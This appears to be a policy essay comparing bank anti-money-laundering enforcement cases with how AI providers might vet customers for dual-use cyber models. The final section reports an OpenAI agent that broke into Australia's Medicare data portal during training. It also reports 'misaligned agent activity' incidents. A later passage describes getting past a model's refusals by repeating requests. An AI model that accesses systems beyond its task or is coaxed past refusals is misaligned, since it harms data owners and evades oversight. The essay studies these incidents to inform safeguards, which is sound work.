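Britain's money laundering regulations are stricter. When sentencing NatWest in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, Cockerill (2021) explained that a bank can commit offenses under them without any criminal intent. A court considers whether the bank followed approved industry guidance. The bank must also be able to show its supervisor that its monitoring suited the risk, so it needs evidence of its reasoning.

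### Design, operation and outcome

A bank's rules might require an analyst to see a contract or invoice before dismissing an alert on a large foreign payment. The rule is part of the program's design, whether analysts follow it is part of its operation, and whether the customer turns out to be a launderer is the outcome.

One bad outcome at a large bank is weak evidence about its program. Suppose 100 launderers try to use a bank whose checks catch 90% of them, which would be very good. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. At least one would almost certainly get past a poor program too, so finding one launderer barely helps a regulator distinguish a good program from a poor one. The regulator has to look at what the bank did with that customer and whether it made the same mistakes with others.

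### What four banks knew

| | NatWest (2021) | TD Bank (2024) | Monzo (2025) | Barclays (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the bank knew** | A gold dealer that was supposed to bring in no cash was depositing up to £1.8 million a day | Since at least 2012, it had monitored almost no domestic electronic transfers | The FCA and its own staff had warned that it did not ask what accounts were for | Police suspected a company of laundering, and a Barclays customer was one of the main recipients of its money |
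| **What failed** | Investigation of alerts, and software that misread cash | Transaction monitoring | Checks and risk assessment when accounts opened | Reassessment when new information arrived |
| **Its own risk rating** | High, then low, then medium, then high | High for a group of products that included the transfers, then medium | "No Identified Risk" by default for personal customers | Low, except for just over a year at medium |
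| **Basis of the penalty** | Three monitoring offenses | Willful failure to maintain a program and file proper reports | Lack of reasonable care, and breach of a restriction | Lack of due skill, care and diligence |
| **Penalty** | £264.8 million | $1.3 billion from FinCEN, and more from other agencies | £21.1 million | £39.3 million |

The NatWest and Barclays cases involved the same criminals. Fowler Oldfield, the gold dealer that banked with NatWest, sent £46.8 million to Stunt & Co, a Barclays customer. Barclays started a serious investigation only in March 2021, after learning that the FCA would prosecute NatWest. The Monzo case, by contrast, arose from the FCA's concerns about how the bank accepted customers, and the penalty did not depend on any particular launderer.

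All four banks pleaded guilty or settled, so nobody tested these versions of events in a full trial. TD Bank neither admitted nor denied many of FinCEN's findings. Howard Kennedy's *NatWest's leaky defence and the importance of the agreed statement of facts* calls it odd that the agreed facts blame only NatWest's front-line controls, with little explanation, and suggests that the agreed statement may have limited the bank's culpability. The facts are probably reliable where they come from dated documents, but the choice of which failures to include was partly negotiated.

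### Low ratings that nobody could explain

NatWest rated Fowler Oldfield high-risk when it opened the account in 2011. In December 2013 the rating dropped to low during a computerized review of the bank's whole portfolio. The system had reclassified the company's business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", which may have caused the drop, but the bank could never say for certain. The rating dropped just after the company had begun depositing large amounts of cash. Its monthly cash deposits rose from about £149,000 in November 2013 to £2.35 million in June 2014.

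TD Bank's explanation was worse. When a regulator found the gap in its monitoring, the bank replied that it had historically classed these transfers as low-risk, but it later admitted that it could find no documents to support this. Its own 2017 assessment had put the transfers in a high-risk group, and a year later the bank lowered the rating to medium without recording why.

A low rating also reduces the chance that anyone will correct it. Barclays held no annual reviews of Stunt & Co in 2018 or 2019 because it did not rate the company high-risk. Even NatWest's high rating of Fowler Oldfield had not guaranteed a review, and the bank held no periodic review of the company in almost five years.

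### Warnings and unmonitored activity

NatWest's staff and software raised 21 internal reports and alerts about Fowler Oldfield from November 2013. Cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under the weight, and staff at one cash center noticed a musty smell that suggested long storage. But the investigators could not see the customer's risk rating or the file describing its expected business. They were under pressure to close alerts within 30 days and relied heavily on the relationship manager, who had argued for taking on the customer. The software also learned from each dismissal, which made future alerts less likely.

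Barclays also failed to bring together the facts it held. In August 2016 it received a police request that identified Stunt & Co as a main recipient of Fowler Oldfield's money. The team that reviewed Stunt & Co's accounts the next month did not know about the request and concluded that the activity fitted the company's business.

In 2012, TD Bank staff proposed monitoring domestic transfers, but a senior manager rejected the idea. The bank later adapted old rules to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. One rule applied only when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days, so a single sender would have had to send Zelle's entire 30-day limit of $10,000 in that time to trigger it. In 2021, managers called new monitoring rules "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. According to FinCEN, the bank willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion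 in suspicious transactions.

Monzo had evidence that its checks were too light. In August 2018 it compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with a shared fraud database, and 8.72% matched. It did not start using the database to screen applicants until July 2020.

In early 2019 Monzo also stopped verifying addresses, and some later applicants gave theirs as Buckingham Palace. Monzo had decided that the check did not reliably indicate criminal tendencies, but 47% of the customers it considered higher-risk had failed it, compared with about 20% of all current-account customers. On those figures, a customer who failed was about three and a half times as likely to be higher-risk as one who passed.

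### Growth and broken restrictions

Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The FCA's complaint was that the bank's controls did not keep up as customers and products multiplied. It did not condemn the original approach, and a consultant had found the bank's policies adequate for its size in 2016. A reasonable decision can therefore become unreasonable if the firm never revisits it.

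TD Bank grew while its managers boasted of running the anti-money-laundering program at a "flat cost". In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts the bank already wanted to close received over $5 billion while the accounts stayed open. As one of the resulting penalties, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, capped TD Bank's American assets at their September 2024 level (OCC (2024)).

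In August 2020, Monzo also accepted a ban, at the FCA's request, on opening accounts for high-risk customers. But over the next two years it opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restrictions, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. Some key employees did not know the restrictions existed.

### How regulators set the penalty

The FCA based Monzo's fine on the revenue connected with each breach. It classed both breaches as negligent or inadvertent, but serious enough to justify 15% of that revenue. It added 20% for aggravating factors such as the earlier warning. For the broken restrictions, this came to only £805,250. The FCA added £10 million because it depends on firms to obey such restrictions, and a small fine might have made growth seem worth the risk. Monzo then got 30% off the total for settling early.

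American penalties can depend on how long a program was deficient. FinCEN could charge TD Bank up to $69,733 a day for lacking an adequate program, or about $25 million a year, regardless of how many launderers used the gap. It could add penalties for each missed report. The Justice Department used a rarer provision that allows up to $500,000 a day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

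NatWest's fine had little to do with profit. Hone (2022), in *R (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank plc*, reports that the bank also had to hand over the £469,047 it had earned in fees from Fowler Oldfield. The fine was more than 560 times that amount, even after a one-third reduction for pleading guilty. The prosecution was the FCA's first criminal case against a firm, according to NYU's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Imposes £264.8 Million Criminal Penalty on National Westminster* (2022).

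### Judgments that survived

Penalty notices rarely show firms that defended themselves successfully, because a regulator issues one only when it finds something wrong. But some of the banks' decisions survived scrutiny. The overall design of NatWest's program mostly followed industry guidance, and the court accepted that the bank had tried to comply. An independent reviewer found that Monzo's lack of its own definition of a politically exposed person needed improvement but broke no rule.

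The FCA also accepted that Monzo's decision to stop verifying addresses did not breach the guidance at the time. It still counted the decision against the bank, because Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK and it had no good way to check that they did. A firm that sets itself a limit needs a way to enforce it, even if the law doesn't require the limit.

*UK Regulator Fines Barclays For Poor Handling Of Financial Crime Risks* (Burroughes, 2025) quotes a Barclays spokesperson as pointing out that the FCA did not find that the bank had breached the money laundering regulations in the Stunt & Co case. The FCA relied on the general duty of care instead. Four months earlier, a jury had acquitted Stunt & Co's owner of money laundering on the basis that he did not know or suspect that the money was criminal. The acquittal did not protect the bank, because the FCA's complaint was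 about how Barclays had responded to the warnings.

In a second case, Barclays failed to make a simple check before opening a client money account for WealthTek, a wealth manager. *FCA fines Barclays £42m over financial crime risks* (Jones, 2025) reports that the FCA's public register would have shown that WealthTek was not permitted to hold client money. The FCA (2025) reduced the fine to £3.1 million, partly because Barclays cooperated and agreed to pay £6.3 million to WealthTek's clients. The FCA penalized Barclays before any court had judged WealthTek, whose principal partner does not go on trial until September 2027.

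The FCA's 2026 case against Sapia Partners concerned the protection of client money, not anti-money-laundering checks. But Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues final notice to Sapia Partners LLP for client money failings* (2026) says the case involved an appointed representative, a firm that does regulated business under another firm's authorization. An AI provider that lets partners serve their own clients could face similar questions about supervision.

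### Experiments on hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether this affects judgments of negligence. One group of participants read evidence as if at a planning hearing and decided whether a city should take a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

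Of those judging in advance, 24% thought the precaution was justified, while 57% of those judging after the flood found the city negligent for not taking it. Telling a further group to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

Judges may do better when detailed law guides them. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked about 900 American judges whether police had enough evidence to justify a search. Some judges decided before the search and others after it had turned up evidence of a crime. The two groups ruled similarly, and they seemed to pay close attention to earlier cases. Negligence in giving someone access to an AI model has no comparable body of law, so a court judging an AI provider may be more like the people who read about the flood.

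The four bank cases don't depend much on hindsight. Bags of cash were strange at a business that wasn't supposed to bring in any, even before the later convictions, and TD Bank's staff wrote down their concerns years before the penalty. Hindsight is more likely to bias judgments of Barclays' original decision to rate Stunt & Co low-risk, because it is hard to read the 2015 application now without thinking about the £46.8 million. The FCA's case is much stronger from August 2016, when the bank had a specific warning.

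### FinCEN's proposal to limit enforcement

The April proposal from FinCEN (2026), which replaces a withdrawn 2024 proposal, could also limit some judgments made in hindsight. BakerHostetler's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains that FinCEN would separate failures to establish a program from failures to maintain one, which is close to the distinction between design and operation. Because the proposal focuses on "significant or systemic" failures, a bank that had properly established its program would be protected from major action over smaller lapses in running it. Other bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice so that it can review an enforcement action, according to Pillsbury (2026).

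Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) argues that many of its core elements restate existing law and supervisory expectations. The proposal was not yet in force in late 2026. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised advice in September on how to prepare for a final rule, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October.

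A rule like this would probably not have protected TD Bank, whose failures were systemic. A bank in Barclays' position, with one badly handled customer, would have a stronger case that the failure was isolated. But the examiner would know about the harm when deciding whether the failure was "significant", and Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that this knowledge would affect the decision.

The proposal could make the problem worse. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN wants to move from judging process toward judging measurable effectiveness. An examiner who measured effectiveness by counting missed launderers would be judging outcomes. The second review by FinCEN is more promising, though it would help more if FinCEN reviewed the original decision before learning what the customer did.

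### When a verified AI customer causes harm

Suppose an AI provider approves a small security-testing firm in March for a model that writes exploits. The firm has a genuine accreditation and two certified testers. In September, one of the testers uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. Whether the provider took reasonable care depends on what it knew, or should have found out, between March and September.

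The provider would resemble Barclays if it had learned in June that an unknown company had bought the firm and had not reviewed the approval. It would resemble NatWest if its filters had flagged four requests about hospital software and four reviewers had each dismissed one without seeing the application or the other flags. It would be closer to TD Bank if applications had tripled while the number of reviewers stayed the same.

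A bad outcome would also be stronger evidence of a bad program than it is at a bank. Suppose only two dishonest firms apply in a year. A program that catches 90% of them has a 19% chance of letting at least one in (1 − 0.9²), and a program that catches half has a 75% chance. If someone thought the two programs equally likely beforehand, learning that a dishonest firm got in should make them about 80% sure it was the worse one. Part of a court's suspicion would therefore be reasonable rather than biased, and the provider would need good evidence to answer it.

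The most useful evidence is a record that the provider made before anyone knew about the harm.

| Record | What it would help to show | The gap at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests of the model before release** | How serious the provider thought misuse could be | Monzo assumed that its products were ordinary |
| **The rules in force on the day of approval** | The standard the reviewer applied | Monzo had no clear definition of a high-risk customer |
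| **The application, and what the reviewer checked independently** | What the provider knew and how it knew it | NatWest relied on its relationship manager's explanations |
| **The risk rating, its reasons and the person responsible** | That somebody weighed the risk | TD Bank could not document its claim of low risk |
| **Every later change to the rating** | Whether new facts led to a new decision | NatWest could not explain its downgrade |
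| **Each alert, what the reviewer could see and why the case closed** | That the review was more than a formality | NatWest's investigators lacked the customer's file |
| **Internal warnings and the replies to them** | Whether managers had a reason for saying no | TD Bank put off new monitoring because of cost |
| **Backlogs and staffing** | Whether reviewers had enough time | TD Bank left thousands of alerts waiting |
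| **Tests of the controls** | Whether the rules worked in practice | Monzo did not adequately test its compliance with the restrictions |

The written reasons for an approval should include the facts against it. A note that the firm was only 14 months old, but that two clients had confirmed its work by telephone, is better evidence of judgment than a form with every box ticked. The provider also needs to keep old versions of its rules, because AI companies change their rules so often that a decision made in March may look careless under September's rules.

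AI providers would have to keep these records for years. The FCA fined Barclays in 2025 over an account the bank had opened in 2015. A provider that had deleted its reasons for approving a customer would struggle to defend the decision after that long.

Records can also hurt a company. TD Bank's internal messages were some of the best evidence against the bank. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI provider to write less down, but that would also remove the evidence of good decisions and leave a court with little to consider except the attack on the hospital.

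A provider could also recreate the foresight half of Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment. It could mix the testing firm's March application with 19 others from the same month, remove the names, and ask outside experts which ones they would approve under the rules of the time, without telling them that any had led to harm. If nearly all the experts approved the firm, that would be good evidence that the approval was reasonable. The test would cover only the approval, so the provider would still have to justify how it monitored the firm from March to September.

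## Where the comparison fails

Bank practice is a useful standard for judging an AI provider only where customer checks could have prevented the harm. Governments could close some of the gaps between the two systems, for example by appointing supervisors and creating an agency to receive reports. Other differences would remain because they come from what AI models are and how people use them.

### When one answer is enough

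Many financial checks depend on the amount of money involved. An occasional customer can avoid due diligence by staying below the FATF's $15,000 threshold, unless something looks suspicious. AI use has no comparable unit for measuring harm, because a user who asks a model one question may do more damage than one who asks a million.

This objection is strongest when a user has nearly finished a dangerous project, such as making a pathogen more harmful, and lacks only one step. It is much weaker for copying a model, which takes a huge number of answers. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges, the campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba would have needed 288,000 accounts instead of about 25,000.

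Cyberattacks fall in between. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill use. A provider could notice that much activity. But a run that long costs only about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a threshold in dollars would be useless. A threshold in tokens might catch the attacker, but also many honest companies that leave programming agents running all day.

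Getting even one dangerous answer may take several attempts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the provider suspends the account after three refusals, the chance drops to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Unlike counting dollars, counting refusals can therefore help here, provided that the person cannot open another account.

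Banks don't rely on transaction amounts alone either, since they must check every account holder and anyone they suspect. So the objection defeats only the part of the comparison that concerns using thresholds to decide whom to check.

### What nobody can take back

A bank that discovers a mistake can sometimes stop the transfer, but an AI provider that closes a customer's account cannot take back the code or instructions its model has already supplied.

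How much this matters depends on what share of the money is recovered. Suppose a bank and an AI provider lose the same amount from each mistake, but the bank recovers a share f and the provider recovers nothing. The bank can then make 1/(1 − f) times as many mistakes for the same total loss. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program froze half of the stolen money that victims reported to it. If all of that went back to the victims, f would be 0.5 and the bank could make twice as many mistakes. But authorities probably recover no more than a few percent of criminal money overall. At 2%, the bank could make only 1.02 times as many mistakes, so banks, too, have to rely mainly on prevention.

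Code also differs from money in ways that the formula leaves out. Criminals can copy and share an exploit, unlike money, so one wrong approval could equip many groups. But an exploit stops working on any computer whose user has installed a fix, whereas stolen money keeps its value.

A provider that has kept the customer's exchanges can identify the flaw the model exploited and warn the software's maker. This is probably the closest it can get to freezing an account, and it is a good reason to be wary of exempting customers in the highest tiers from data retention. No similar remedy exists in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

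Irreversibility undermines the bank practices that allow late checks, especially the postponed verification in simplified due diligence. It makes checks before access more important, so it is a poor argument against them.

Publishing a model's parameters is even harder to undo than approving the wrong customer, because anyone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor its use.

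### Open-weight and foreign substitutes

If OpenAI and Anthropic refuse someone access, that person can still download an open-weight model without an identity check. If that model were as good as theirs, customer checks would stop very few people while burdening honest users.

In all recent tests, open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, but not by much. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. It performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it probably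 had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a gap of 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. That figure comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI measured it. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months in early 2026.

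The choice of test affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public test questions, even by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. The real gap may therefore be somewhat larger than the one measured on public benchmarks.

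The substitutes are also cheap. A 100-million-token attack run that cost $85 with a closed model cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro wasn't a full replacement, because it got less far through the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. But a launderer whom banks refuse may have to pay a professional to move the money, while a refused AI user may save money by accepting a weaker model.

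The usual reply is that a few months' delay is worth having. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have similar abilities without the same safeguards. Suppose vetted defenders find 10,000 serious flaws and software makers can fix 1,000 a month. If open-weight models catch up after four months, 6,000 flaws will still be open, compared with 3,000 if they take seven months.

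The rate of 1,000 a month is invented, but slow repair is a real problem. In June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one case, just visiting a website allowed an attacker to take files from the visitor's computer. The preparation time is therefore much less useful if software makers take a long time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

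It is not yet clear how much harm the delay prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert revisits an earlier argument that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine", because GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos with little public sign of serious consequences. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, called "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders report flaws too, and a count of new vulnerabilities doesn't show how many of them criminals used.

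Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. That seems right about hospitals, and is also why it makes sense to give them early access to stronger closed models.

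The comparison still holds for a model that is well ahead of anything people can download, but substitutes limit how long a particular restriction is useful. Once an open-weight model writes exploits equally well, a provider should consider relaxing its checks on that task. It might keep some of them, because running a large model privately takes equipment and skill, and a careless criminal may still try the convenient service first. Banks face less pressure to keep reconsidering their rules, since a current account will probably be about as useful to a launderer next year as it is now.

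### Proof of funds and proof of permission

Identity and ownership documents show little about what a customer intends to do, and in dual-use work intent may be the only difference between a professional and a criminal. A bank investigating laundering has a somewhat easier question to answer, because the crime depends on where the money came from, and the customer can produce evidence about something that has already happened.

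For a security test, the closest equivalent is proof that the owner of the system agreed to it.

| | Source of funds | Permission for a security test |
|---|---|---|
| **What it concerns** | A past event, such as the sale of a house | Planned work on a particular system |
| **Who can confirm it** | An employer, a buyer or a tax office | Someone with authority over the system |
| **When the provider or bank must ask again** | When unexplained money arrives | When the target or the agreed dates change |
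| **What it leaves open** | How the customer will spend the money | Whether the tester will stay within the agreed limits |

Whether a tester has permission is a better guide to the danger than a payslip is, because breaking into a system without permission is the offense. But Anthropic collects rather weak evidence of permission. It takes the word of in-house and government teams that each test is authorized. The evidence it lists for commercial testing firms doesn't include even this confirmation, although those firms mostly work on other people's systems. A contract or reference from an earlier job isn't evidence of permission for the next one.

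Better evidence could greatly reduce the share of approved applicants who are dishonest. Suppose 1 applicant in 10,000 intends to misuse the model. An identity check passes 99% of honest applicants and 70% of dishonest ones, many of whom have genuine passports. About 1 in 14,000 of those who pass is dishonest. If a check on permission instead passed 95% of honest applicants and only 10% of dishonest ones, about 1 in 95,000 of those who pass would be dishonest. These rates are invented, and a provider would struggle to measure the real ones because so few cases are discovered.

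Anthropic already uses a technical check of control when cloud customers link their accounts. A provider could ask the owner of a target system to place a code on it before a test. An intruder who already controlled the system could also place the code, so the provider should contact a named person at the organization as well. This method wouldn't suit a researcher who looks for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, since there is no outside system to protect.

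Banks, like AI providers, struggle to judge a customer's intent, especially when someone finances terrorism from a lawful salary. Identity checks still deter some abusers and make others easier to trace, so they can be useful for AI access too. But complete identity and ownership documents don't show that someone is safe to trust with dual-use tools.

### Stolen, shared and automated accounts

Customer due diligence mainly establishes who is responsible for an account, but someone else may be using it. The problem is worse in AI's restricted tiers, where customers who pass stricter checks get more powerful tools, which makes their logins more attractive to thieves. AI companies have responded with security conditions that are not in FATF Recommendation 10.

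OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a credential that cannot leave their physical security key, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a member registers a new key, OpenAI also checks signed information from the key about its model. A member who loses every sign-in method must use a recovery key and wait 48 hours before completing the recovery. Support staff cannot bypass this process, which should stop a thief from gaining access by posing as the member. But an honest member who also loses the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

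Anthropic puts more emphasis on the credentials that software uses. An API key is like a long password that lets a program use a model without a person logging in. If a thief steals a key at a random moment, it will keep working for an average of three and a half days if the owner replaces it weekly, or about six months if the owner replaces it yearly. In its developer console, Anthropic now requires Red Team and Specialized customers to turn off API keys, and it will stop allowing them for Defense Access on 15 December. It recommends a system that gives programs short-lived credentials instead.

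Seat limits discourage sharing. On the same console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 people for Red Team Access or 25 for Specialized Access. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose special access until it removes enough people. Organizations must also attest that they control outgoing network traffic, which can help contain a stolen account or a misdirected agent.

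A hardware security key shows only that somebody with the key was present at login. That person may not be the approved user, because an employee can lend a colleague the key and its PIN. Seat limits apply to people, so they don't cap how many software agents each person runs. If 75 approved testers each run 20 agents, 1,500 agents may be working at once, and nobody will read everything they do.

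Banks also protect logins, but mostly under payment and information-security rules. EU payment law, for instance, generally requires two forms of authentication for online payments. Businesses also limit what each employee can do with the company's account. An AI provider could similarly give every agent its own credential, tied to a named person and an approved target.

Account security is a gap in the FATF model, but a weak reason to reject the wider comparison with banks. An AI provider that copied only customer due diligence would leave out account security, one of its best protections against the misuse of verified accounts.

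### Harm that no customer intended

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with the routine task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

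Customer screening could not have prevented the access, because there was no customer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that it took place during internal training and evaluation. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

A customer could cause a similar accident. A hospital's finance department might ask an agent the same question about medical spending for an honest reason, and checking the hospital's identity, ownership and purpose would reveal nothing wrong. The standard safeguards on a public model should make such a break-in less likely, but they would work by restraining the model rather than by screening customers.

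Other incidents suggest that the problem is wider than one agent. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

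The best reply is that banks don't only screen; they also keep records and report promptly, which helps whatever the cause of the harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. Its reporting was much worse. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, calculates that OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days and took another 30 to tell the government. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

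A provider could also apply to itself some of the security conditions that apply to its customers. Controls on outgoing traffic might have helped here, but a list of permitted websites probably would not have been enough, because the Medicare portal was a sensible place to look for spending figures and the agent got in through its public reporting interface. OpenAI would have needed to notice what the agent was sending to the site, or to stop it from sending commands at all.

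The comparison with customer screening is useful for deliberate misuse by customers, but it fails when a model causes harm on its own. Banks rely on separate controls, not customer due diligence, to prevent losses caused by their own staff or by software such as a faulty trading program. If the Australian government sued over the Medicare breach, OpenAI's files on its customers would be irrelevant. The court would need to know how the company tested its agent, what limits it set and why it took so long to notice the break-in.
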